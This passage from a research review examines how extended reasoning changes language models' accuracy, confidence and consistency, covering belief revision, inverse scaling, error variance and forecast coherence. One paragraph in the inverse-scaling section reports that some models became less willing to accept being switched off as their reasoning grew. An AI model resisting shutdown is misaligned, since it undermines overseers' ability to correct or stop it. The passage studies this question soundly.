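The content of the reasoning affected accuracy. The original reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points, while random tokens of the same length changed it by at most about 4 points in either direction. Reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by as much as 18 points.

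Models also grew more confident as they reasoned, whether they were right or wrong. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. So reasoning can correct many first answers and still leave a model too confident in its wrong answers.

Ballon and colleagues then tested whether a model could recover from a bad start. They took partial chains that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model, which either answered at once or continued reasoning first. The table gives the range of results on GPQA Diamond across pairs of models.

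| What the second model did | Given the first 20% of the chain | Given the first 80% of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at once and was right | 21–34% | 16–25% |
| Answered at once and repeated the wrong answer | 28–51% | 50–66% |
| Continued reasoning and was right | 43–68% | 26–50% |
| Continued reasoning and repeated the wrong answer | 15–33% | 30–57% |

More reasoning made recovery much more likely at both points, but recovery was less likely when the faulty chain was longer. The difference between the two points is probably partly because a chain that still points to a wrong answer after 80 per cent of its length is more likely to come from a hard question than one that does so after 20 per cent. The comparison between answering at once and continuing is fairer, because both start from the same question and partial chain.

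Revision becomes rare once a reasoning model has written down an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did on mathematics problems after the first answer appeared in the chain of thought. More than 90 per cent of the later passages that reached an answer repeated the first one or gave another correct version of it in different wording. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent of these passages replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

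All the reasoning after the first answer used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Many of these first answers were right, and confirming a right answer is harmless, so the 90 per cent does not measure entrenchment. But the checking rarely corrected the wrong ones. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek R1's checks after an initial answer corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

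These results are compatible with the large gains that Ballon and colleagues measured, because most of the useful revision seems to happen before the model writes its first answer. A conflict between the model's beliefs may therefore be more likely to change the answer if it comes up while the model is still working towards one than if it comes up during a final check.

All of these tests use questions with right and wrong answers, so a model's ability to solve them affects how its beliefs appear to change. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They then test whether a model's beliefs are consistent before and after more text enters its context. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics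 did. The models with that training also made more logical errors, so a model can keep its beliefs steady and still reason badly.

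## When more thinking makes answers worse or less stable

Most of the comparisons so far tested a model with reasoning against the same model with little or none, and reasoning usually helped. But a model that already reasons may gain nothing from reasoning longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, contradicted itself on more reversed questions with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024.

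Researchers use three comparisons to study longer reasoning, and each leaves different explanations open.

| Comparison | Why the lengths differ | What else could affect the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large thinking budgets on the same questions | The experimenter changes the setting | The instruction may change more than the length |
| Short and long chains on one question, with the same budget | Chance | A chain may run long because the model got stuck |
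| Questions that draw short chains and questions that draw long ones | The questions differ | Harder questions draw longer chains and more mistakes |

Researchers can test how the length of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy only by changing its token budget. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 95 per cent right, and writes 5,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 50 per cent right. It is wrong more often when it writes more, but limiting it to 500 tokens on the hard questions might lower its accuracy there to 30 per cent.

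Comparing several chains of thought on the same question keeps the difficulty constant, but an unusually long chain may still be the result of a mistake rather than its cause.

### Tasks on which accuracy fell

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on tasks they built to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They varied the reasoning budget by putting a keyword such as "think harder" and a maximum number of tokens in the prompt, or by using the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In a separate test, they did not set a reasoning length, but collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

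In the simplest task, the prompt lists an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements, and the model has to count the fruits. The answer is always 2. The table shows the results for three of the models as the budget grew.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant probabilities | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | Little change |
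| Counting, with irrelevant Python code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | Little change |
| Predicting students' grades | Larger errors | No clear trend | Larger errors |
| Logic-grid puzzles | Rose, fell, then rose again | No clear trend | Fell |

The effect looked much larger when R1 chose how long to reason. When the counting questions included five irrelevant statements about probability, R1 got about 70 per cent right with its shortest chains of reasoning and about 30 per cent with its longest. Length may not have caused the errors, because getting caught up in the irrelevant statements would both lengthen the chain and make a wrong answer more likely.

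All three models also did worse on the logic puzzles when their answers were longer. The 16,000-token limit left enough room, since the largest puzzles need about 6,400 tokens under ideal conditions. In the shortest answers, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they often tried one arrangement after another and rechecked deductions that were already sound.

In their reasoning on the counting tasks, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use everything in the prompt. A familiar framing could also mislead them. One question stated that a room of *n* people has a 50.7 per cent chance of containing two who share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and attempted the usual calculation instead of answering 1. The model o3 did better when the prompt contained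 more irrelevant statements, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

In the grades task, the model was given facts about a student's life and predicted a grade. Study hours correlated with the true grades at 0.73. As its reasoning budget grew, Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which predicted the grades less well. When the prompt included other students' grades as examples, it kept relying on study hours at every budget. Longer reasoning brought in more factors, but the model needed data to weigh them properly. A model choosing between two of its own beliefs could face the same difficulty.

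Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no correct answer. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76 per cent and R1's barely changed. Answers to most of their other safety questions showed no clear trend.

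The researchers designed the tasks to produce these failures. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. The results show that a larger reasoning budget can make a model's answers worse, but not how often it does.

### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

Longer reasoning gives a model no new information about an obscure date it didn't learn in training. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without giving them internet access. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They lengthened the reasoning with the developers' settings or, for some open-weight models, by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

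For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. One of them, o4-mini, wrote more than eight times as many tokens and answered almost the same share of questions correctly. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

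The reasoning budget mainly changed how willing the models were to answer. On SimpleQA, 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's new errors were on questions it had declined at the low setting. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but for 93 per cent of the errors that disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extra contradictions at the larger budget probably arose because it declined less often, since most involved questions it had sometimes declined at the smaller budget.

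Zhao and colleagues also found signs of confirmation bias. In one chain of thought, GPT-OSS-20B first suggested that a researcher "maybe" received an honour in 2005 and later presented this as fairly certain. In between, it had found no evidence and had only invented details that fitted the guess.

Their other evidence for this bias is weaker than it looks. On SimpleQA, GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers first appeared 46 per cent of the way through the chain at low effort and 17 per cent of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the model generated roughly three times as many tokens before its wrong answer first appeared, and also far more tokens afterwards, than it did at low effort.

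The paper gives a theoretical reason for the lack of progress. If a question contains no clues to its answer, reasoning can only process what the model already contains, so it can't add information about the fact. This limits the model's accuracy, but its quick answers may fall well below that limit, because reasoning can help it recall something they would miss. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smaller budget cut their reasoning short. They gained nothing more at 2,048.

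### Uneven results on simple questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compared models with and without extended thinking on 100 questions that most people would find easy, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Thinking raised accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

Those averages combine large gains and losses. On questions about what people mean or expect socially, GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points and Opus 4.6 gained 33.3. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions where naive physics gives the wrong answer, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions whose answer depends on how much of the sentence a phrase applies to. Tang suggests that a model's first answer is sometimes right and further reasoning replaces it with a wrong one.

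Each category has only five questions, which is too few to establish this. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model would mean three. The category scores also fit three runs, since 26.7 per cent is 4 out of 15, whereas ten runs would produce scores in steps of 2 points. If one question changes from always right to always wrong, the category's score falls by 20 points, which is as much as Opus 4.6 lost.

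### Low and high effort in late 2026

Tests on the newest models give a more favourable picture of longer reasoning. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 groups of four simple prompts. The prompts in a group pose the same kind of problem with different names, order or layout, and the right answer may differ between them. The researchers ran each prompt six times and estimated the chance that a model would get all four prompts right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row:

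score for a group = product over its four prompts of C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

Here *c* is the number of correct runs for a prompt, and C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. If a model gets one prompt right in five of six runs and the other three prompts right in every run, the group scores 5/15, or one third. Each arrow in the table goes from low effort to the highest effort tested.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Chance of 16 correct answers |
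|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 74% → 92% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 63% → 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 35% → 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 66% → 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 → 5,162 | 61% → 63% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 70% → 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 87% → 86% |

More reasoning effort made most of these models more reliable, and the small falls for the last two are within the margin of error. Models that barely reasoned at low effort tended to gain most. For Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort added 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on visual ones, where reasoning can't correct a misread image. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the scores do not measure reliability on everyday questions.

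Other recent tests show that the effect depends on the model and the task. *SciResearch-Eval* reports that higher effort helped Claude 5.5 models and GPT-6 Astra on scientific judgment tasks in a pre-registered test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on identifying the meaning of a word in context. The gain was 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which was already 95 per cent accurate, and 7.3 points for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano.

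More reasoning effort can make a model less accurate. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two models, Sol and Gemini, on 200 questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. Higher effort raised the share of questions that Sol answered fully correctly from 59.5 to 74 per cent but lowered Gemini's from 15.5 to 8 per cent.

As with reworded questions, the average can stay the same while individual answers change. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs with about 2,400 tokens of reasoning each, then with about 10,400. It agreed with the reference grades 84 per cent of the time in both runs, but ten of its decisions changed, and the changes cancelled out. Some of those decisions might also have changed on a second run at the same setting.

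*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that six models ended their reasoning 5.6 to 13.4 points below the highest accuracy measured along the way. Stopping early would recover less than this gap, because nobody knows the best stopping point in advance and the highest of several noisy measurements is partly luck. The loss also varied widely between chains that the same model wrote for the same question, so the average effect of length predicts little about any single run.

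### Steady mistakes and scattered ones

Accuracy does not show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the wrong one in 40% of runs. Each answer is scored 1 for the option it picks and 0 for the other. A wrong answer then has a squared error of 2, because it is off by 1 on both options, and the average squared error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The average answer gives 0.6 to the right option and 0.4 to the wrong one, so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance.

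Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

In this example it is 0.48/0.8, or 60 per cent. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version that penalises each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right option. They found similar results with squared errors.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias² and 0.10 from variance. Its error-incoherence is 25 per cent. If bias² falls to 0.10 and variance stays the same, the error halves to 0.20 but error-incoherence doubles to 50 per cent, even though the answers are as scattered as before.

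Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with 30 attempts at each. Their results differ across the three ways of comparing lengths:

- Questions that drew longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. These questions were also harder.
- On the same science question, answers with longer than usual reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than those with shorter reasoning, although accuracy was about the same.
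- Larger budgets raised accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

The comparison within each question is good evidence that naturally longer chains were less stable. Accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, so a smaller total error can't explain the higher ratio. But the budget results suggest that length itself was not the cause. For the models whose error-incoherence fell as they became more accurate, variance must have fallen proportionally more than total error. A likely explanation is that a model writes more when it is unsure how to proceed, and the same uncertainty makes its answers vary more.

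Hägele and colleagues think that larger reasoning budgets may help models backtrack and correct errors. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3's reasoning by counting how often it wrote "Wait". The frequency of "Wait" had no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions, and it correlated with higher error-incoherence on general knowledge.

Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. In tests using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² and variance are both 0.10, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.025 and error-incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent.

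In the paper's best-known result, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

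Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the measure itself could produce the trend with size. In the two-option example, a model that is wrong in a fraction *w* of runs has an error of 2*w* and a variance of 2*w*(1 − *w*), so its error-incoherence is 1 − *w*, which is its accuracy. Models that are right 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the time therefore score 90 per cent and 10 per cent, although they contradict themselves equally often.

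Graham and colleagues found the same problem in the logarithmic version. A model that gives the right answer in eight of nine attempts scores 1.0, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine scores 0.125. The researchers then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. This casts serious doubt on the claim about size, but much less on the comparison of short and long chains, where accuracy stayed about the same.

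### How reasoning can create a difference in belief

In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, each attempt had its own reasoning, so they could not tell how much of the scatter arose during the reasoning and how much when the model gave its answer. Smolin and Wilder separated the two by sampling several answers from the same reasoning. For 30 cases in each of their three fields, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times without settling on a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 probabilities per case.

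If the reasoning made no difference, probabilities that followed the same stretch would be no closer together than any others. Their figure of about half for the variation that comes from the reasoning is the typical value of

variance between stretches / (variance between stretches + variance within them)

If the 25 probabilities for a patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the share is 0.5, two answers will typically differ by 10 points when they follow the same reasoning and by 14 when they follow different reasoning.

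In the game Werewolf, for example, one chain of thought might begin with a player's silence and another with the same player's vote. The starting point may be due to chance, but every later step can build on it, so the two chains can end with different, equally well-argued views of the player. The difference also affects the model's decisions, which answers from the same stretch of reasoning generally predicted better than answers from another stretch did. By the working definition, the model therefore has partly different beliefs about the player in the two runs.

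The experiment had no condition without reasoning, so it does not show that reasoning increases the total variation. Without a chain of thought, all the randomness comes when the model picks its answer, and reasoning may only move some of it earlier. On most of the medical tasks, more reasoning made the probabilities GPT-5 gave vary less across repeated runs.

### Instability on one prompt and conflict between framings

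Graham and colleagues note that a model without conflicting beliefs may still answer one prompt in several ways, either because the question is ambiguous and different runs answer different readings of it, or because the model has no preference and picks an option only because the prompt requires one. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes and asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times, mostly with reasoning off. On average, the models took the equivalent of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question.

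The same researchers separate instability from framing effects by measuring the spread of a model's answers with −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of answers that take one position:

total spread = average spread within each framing + spread between framings

Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the river and the salt flat show both parts of the spread. Under one word order, 1 per cent of its answers implied that the river is further south, compared with 63 per cent under the other. The pooled figure is 32 per cent, which gives a total spread of 0.63. The spread within each word order averages 0.36, and the remaining 0.27, about 43 per cent of the total, comes from the change in word order.

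Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three framings, such as a neutral version, one with a tip and one with a threat. Where a model's answers varied noticeably, they varied several times as much within framings as between them. Most of that variation came from models the researchers had trained further on narrow data, such as insecure code. The unmodified models' answers hardly varied.

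A model's answers can be stable on each prompt and still conflict between prompts, if it always gets one version of a problem wrong and the others right. *Humanity's First Exam* tests each problem with a group of four prompts. Prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs accounted for about half of the shortfall from a perfect score. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 per cent of the groups with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

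Instability can also look like a framing effect if researchers ask each version of the question only once. A model that answers Yes 70 per cent of the time under each of two equivalent framings will give different answers in 42 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If a larger reasoning budget raises both rates to 95 per cent, the figure falls to 9.5 per cent, even though the framing never had an effect and the model had no conflict to reconcile.

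## Consistency within one conversation and across separate ones

A model can reconcile conflicting answers from separate conversations only if its reasoning in one conversation brings up what it would answer in the other. Forecasts test this well because a model can't become consistent just by getting every answer right.

### Thirty scenarios, asked apart and together

For *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry and colleagues built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Ten scenarios test whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100 per cent (normalization). Ten test whether a more demanding event ever gets a higher probability than a less demanding one (monotonicity), with six thresholds in each scenario. The other ten describe one event in two ways and test whether both descriptions get the same probability (extensionality).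 A model that violates any of these requirements is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

The table gives four conflicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered each question in a separate conversation.

| Requirement | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins it: 55% |
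| Normalization | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of it: 80% |
| Extensionality | Direct conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027: 3% | The death toll from that conflict reaches four figures before 2027: 10% |

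Across separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and requirement. The researchers then asked the related questions one after another in a single conversation, so that each model could see its earlier answers. The violation rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini, and Gemma 4 31B violated a requirement in only one of 30 scenarios. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without extended reasoning, also became much more consistent.

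The rates for separate conversations probably overstate how often the models held seriously different views, because any deviation counts as a violation, even one caused only by random variation. On Paleka and colleagues' measure, Gemini's answers about the Democrat score about 0.0025, well under the 0.01 threshold for a failure. Its answers about Taiwan score about 0.079, which is well above the threshold and much harder to dismiss.

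A few of the pairs are also not strict opposites or equivalents. Elon Musk could resign as chief executive of Tesla without anyone removing him, so the probabilities that Tesla removes him and that he stays can add up to less than 100 per cent without being inconsistent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

### What seeing the earlier answer changes

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability. They think the conflicts between conversations arise because a model has no lasting set of probabilities that every conversation draws on.

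However, a model can easily agree with earlier answers it can see. Once the context contains a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat wins, the model only has to subtract 50 from 100 to give a consistent probability that someone else wins. Its second answer may then reveal little about what it would otherwise have estimated. The order of the questions also matters. If Gemini had started with the other question and answered 55 per cent, it would have had to give the Democrat 45 per cent to be consistent. The low violation rate is therefore good evidence that these models avoid contradicting answers they can see, but no evidence that they choose the better answer.

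Separate conversations share the model's weights, so the claim about a common representation is also too strong if it means that they share nothing. Smolin and Wilder found that answers given after one stretch of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, and Gemini's two estimates for the Democrat, 50 per cent and an implied 45 per cent, are fairly close. More likely, the weights give a rough estimate, which the model turns into a precise number differently in each conversation.

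Gemini, at its low reasoning setting, and Gemma, with its reasoning mode on, both often contradicted themselves across conversations, so reasoning was not enough to make their answers consistent. This would be expected if their reasoning rarely included the related question. The experiment did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning helps.

Bringing up the other question might not have been enough. Gemini could have considered both questions in each conversation and still settled on 50 and 50 when asked about the Democrat, but 55 and 45 when asked about everyone else. Each conversation would be consistent in itself, but the two would contradict each other. To be consistent across conversations, the model has to reach the same numbers whichever question it starts from.

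In an older study, Paleka and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one, asking each question in a separate call. On questions from news articles, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed 52 per cent of the negation checks and 53 per cent of the paraphrase checks. GPT-4o-mini, which gave only a number, failed 43 and 27 per cent. Of the ten kinds of check, o1-mini did worse on seven and better on three, including both kinds that multiply conditional probabilities. The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because these are different models from 2024 and o1-mini's answers may simply have varied more from run to run. Still, there is no sign in these results that reasoning made forecasts agree across separate calls.

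Andrews and Sarkar tested consistency within a single conversation where the model had no earlier answer to copy. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 stock-return events in one prompt instead of separately, its inconsistency fell almost to zero, to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. But asking about pairs of events that constrain each other less made the model more inconsistent than asking about each event alone, so the benefit came from seeing closely related questions rather than more questions.

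Giving the model the same starting information can make its answers more consistent even when each question is asked in a separate conversation. The answers became more consistent when the prompt listed how often the stock's past returns had fallen in each range, but much less consistent when the prompt told the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment. This is probably because the listed counts are identical in every conversation, whereas a model that has to count and then adjust can do so differently each time.

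### A choice that nobody wrote down

Even within one conversation, a model may not keep to a choice it has not written down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* with a game like 20 Questions. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one secretly, then had another model try to identify the choice with yes-or-no questions.

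After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen. The question never appeared in the main game, so it could not affect later answers. They counted how often the choice changed from one turn to the next, and a judge model checked whether the answers in the main game contradicted one another.

GPT-4o's choice changed on 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent of turns with named things. The table shows the results for three models that the researchers ran both with and without reasoning. Each arrow points from the result without reasoning to the result with it.

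| Model | Turns on which the chosen number changed | Turns on which the chosen thing changed | Number games with contradictory answers | Thing games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 | 17% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 43% → 0% | 0% → 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% → 54% | 38% → 27% | 81% → 29% | 41% → 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% → 71% | 12% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 3% → 2% |

Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often the choice changed, but it greatly reduced contradictory answers for DeepSeek, and for Seed in the number game. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overthink simple tasks, but Claude's results in the number game go against this explanation. The team could not set the temperature to zero for some of the reasoning versions, including Claude's, so chance may explain part of the change.

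A person playing this game remembers the item they picked. A model that replies only that it has made its choice leaves no record of the item. When later asked about the item, it may pick one that fits the answers so far, and several may fit. A reasoning model might name the item in its reasoning, but this helps on later turns only if the reasoning stays in the context. The choice became stable when the researchers put the chosen item in the context.

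A model's choices can also become more stable without its answers becoming more consistent, and vice versa. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its later choices close to its first one. This reduced the share of turns on which the choice changed from 37 to 14 per cent, but every number game still contained a contradiction. A different training objective reduced the share of games with contradictions from 100 to 14 per cent but barely made the choice more stable.

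### Answers that survive a change of context

A belief that a model holds firmly should survive irrelevant changes to the context. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this by adding a sentence on the same topic that had no bearing on the answer. For example, they put a remark about tourists visiting an ancient castle in front of an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measured how far the two sets of answers differed:

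consistency = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

The distance runs from 0 to 1. This score falls when a model always gives one answer to the original question and always gives a second answer to the altered versions. A count of how often the model repeats itself would not fall in that case.

The study covers 26 models, 16 on all six benchmarks and ten on high-school statistics only. Answers that stayed the same across contexts were more likely to be right. On arithmetic problems, a right answer had a higher consistency score than a wrong one 92 per cent of the time. When answers were scored instead by agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question, the figure was 86 per cent. On short factual questions, the two figures were 82 and 79 per cent.

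When two of its answers conflict, a model could keep the one that stays the same across more changes of context. But consistency is a weak sign of correctness on some subjects. On the statistics questions, the consistency score ranked right answers above wrong ones only 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A model that has learned a mistake thoroughly will repeat it in every context. Wu and colleagues also found that newer models tended to be more consistent on these questions, but they did not isolate the effect of reasoning.

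Staying consistent is much harder when the context pushes towards a wrong answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after other speakers in the prompt agreed on him.

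The researchers thought that a model would hold on to a fact more firmly if it also knew related facts. For each question, they wrote about eight questions about the right answer's background and associations, and combined the results:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is the share of right answers to the main question, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for the *m* related questions. If a model always gets the main question right but gets two related ones right 90 and 40 per cent of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

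When other speakers in the prompt pushed a different answer, accuracy fell less on facts with high scores. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35 per cent of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35 per cent with the lowest. For the version of the model that reasons at length, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

The smaller drops in accuracy suggest that reasoning helps a model resist, but differences in the two versions' training weaken the comparison. The reasoning version also declined to answer more often when it had learned few related facts, and the accuracy figures exclude declined questions. Still, declining may be the better response when the model has no good way to settle a conflict.

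### Bringing the related questions together

If a model does not bring up related questions by itself, a program can ask them. The program that Paleka and colleagues tried on GPT-4o-mini in December 2024, ArbitrageForecaster, does this. Gemini's answers about the 2028 election show the steps:

1. The program asks the model for the probability that a Democrat wins and gets 50 per cent.
2. It has a language model write a related question, in this case the negation, and gets an answer of 55 per cent in a separate call.
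3. It calculates the consistent pair of probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the original pair.
4. It returns the new probability for the original question.

For a question and its negation, the calculation in step 3 averages the log-odds that the two answers imply:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = ½ [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)]

Here *p* is the model's probability for the event, *q* its probability for the negation and *p*′ the adjusted probability. With *p* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.55, the program would return a *p*′ of about 47.5 per cent for the Democrat and leave 52.5 per cent for everyone else, which removes the sure loss. It weights both answers equally and does not evaluate the reasons for either.

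One round of adjustment may not be enough, because the program finds new related questions for each question it receives. Suppose the model gives 50 per cent to a question, 60 per cent to a paraphrase, and 70 per cent to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program compares the original with the first paraphrase and adjusts its answer to about 55 per cent. But if someone asks the first paraphrase directly, the program compares it with the second one and returns about 65 per cent, so the two adjusted answers still conflict.

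Paleka and colleagues therefore ran the program on its own output, so that each round adjusted the forecasts from the round before. Using all ten of their checks takes 49 model calls per question in one round and 49ʳ in *r* rounds, or more than 5.7 million in four. They estimated that this would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four at GPT-4o-mini's prices. They ran the program with only one or two kinds of check at a time.

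The table gives the results on questions from news articles. The first three rows show the share of checks the model failed. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| | No adjustment | Four rounds on negation | Four rounds on paraphrase | Four rounds on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| "A and B" compared with A and with B | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% |
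| Forecasting error (Brier score) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 |

Working on negation nearly removed the conflicts between questions and their negations, but it more than tripled the failures on "A and B" and made the forecasts less accurate. Working on paraphrases improved accuracy slightly but did not reduce the negation conflicts.

Repairing one kind of conflict can create another. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 30 per cent and "A and B" 25 per cent, which is consistent. It also gives 80 per cent to the negation of A and 60 per cent to the negation of "A and B". Adjusting each probability to agree with that of its negation gives about 25 per cent for A and 32 per cent for "A and B". This removes both conflicts with the negations but makes "A and B" more probable than A.

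### Repairing newer forecasts

Later work gives the reconciling model the reasons behind each forecast as well as the numbers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues explain why this matters in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 50 per cent chance that she wins by at least 5 per cent. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45 per cent. If the right probabilities are 50 and 40 per cent, this improves both forecasts. But if they are 40 and 30 per cent, it makes the first forecast wrong when it was already right. The two numbers alone can't show which case applies, but the reasoning behind them might. One forecast may rest on party politics and the other on the state of the economy, and a good forecast would use both.

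Yuan and colleagues' system starts with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which can search the web. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question, and GPT-5.1 answers all of them separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group of questions, probabilities and reasoning in one prompt and gives a new probability. They trained this smaller model to reduce its error on past events, the conflicts within each group, and the distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

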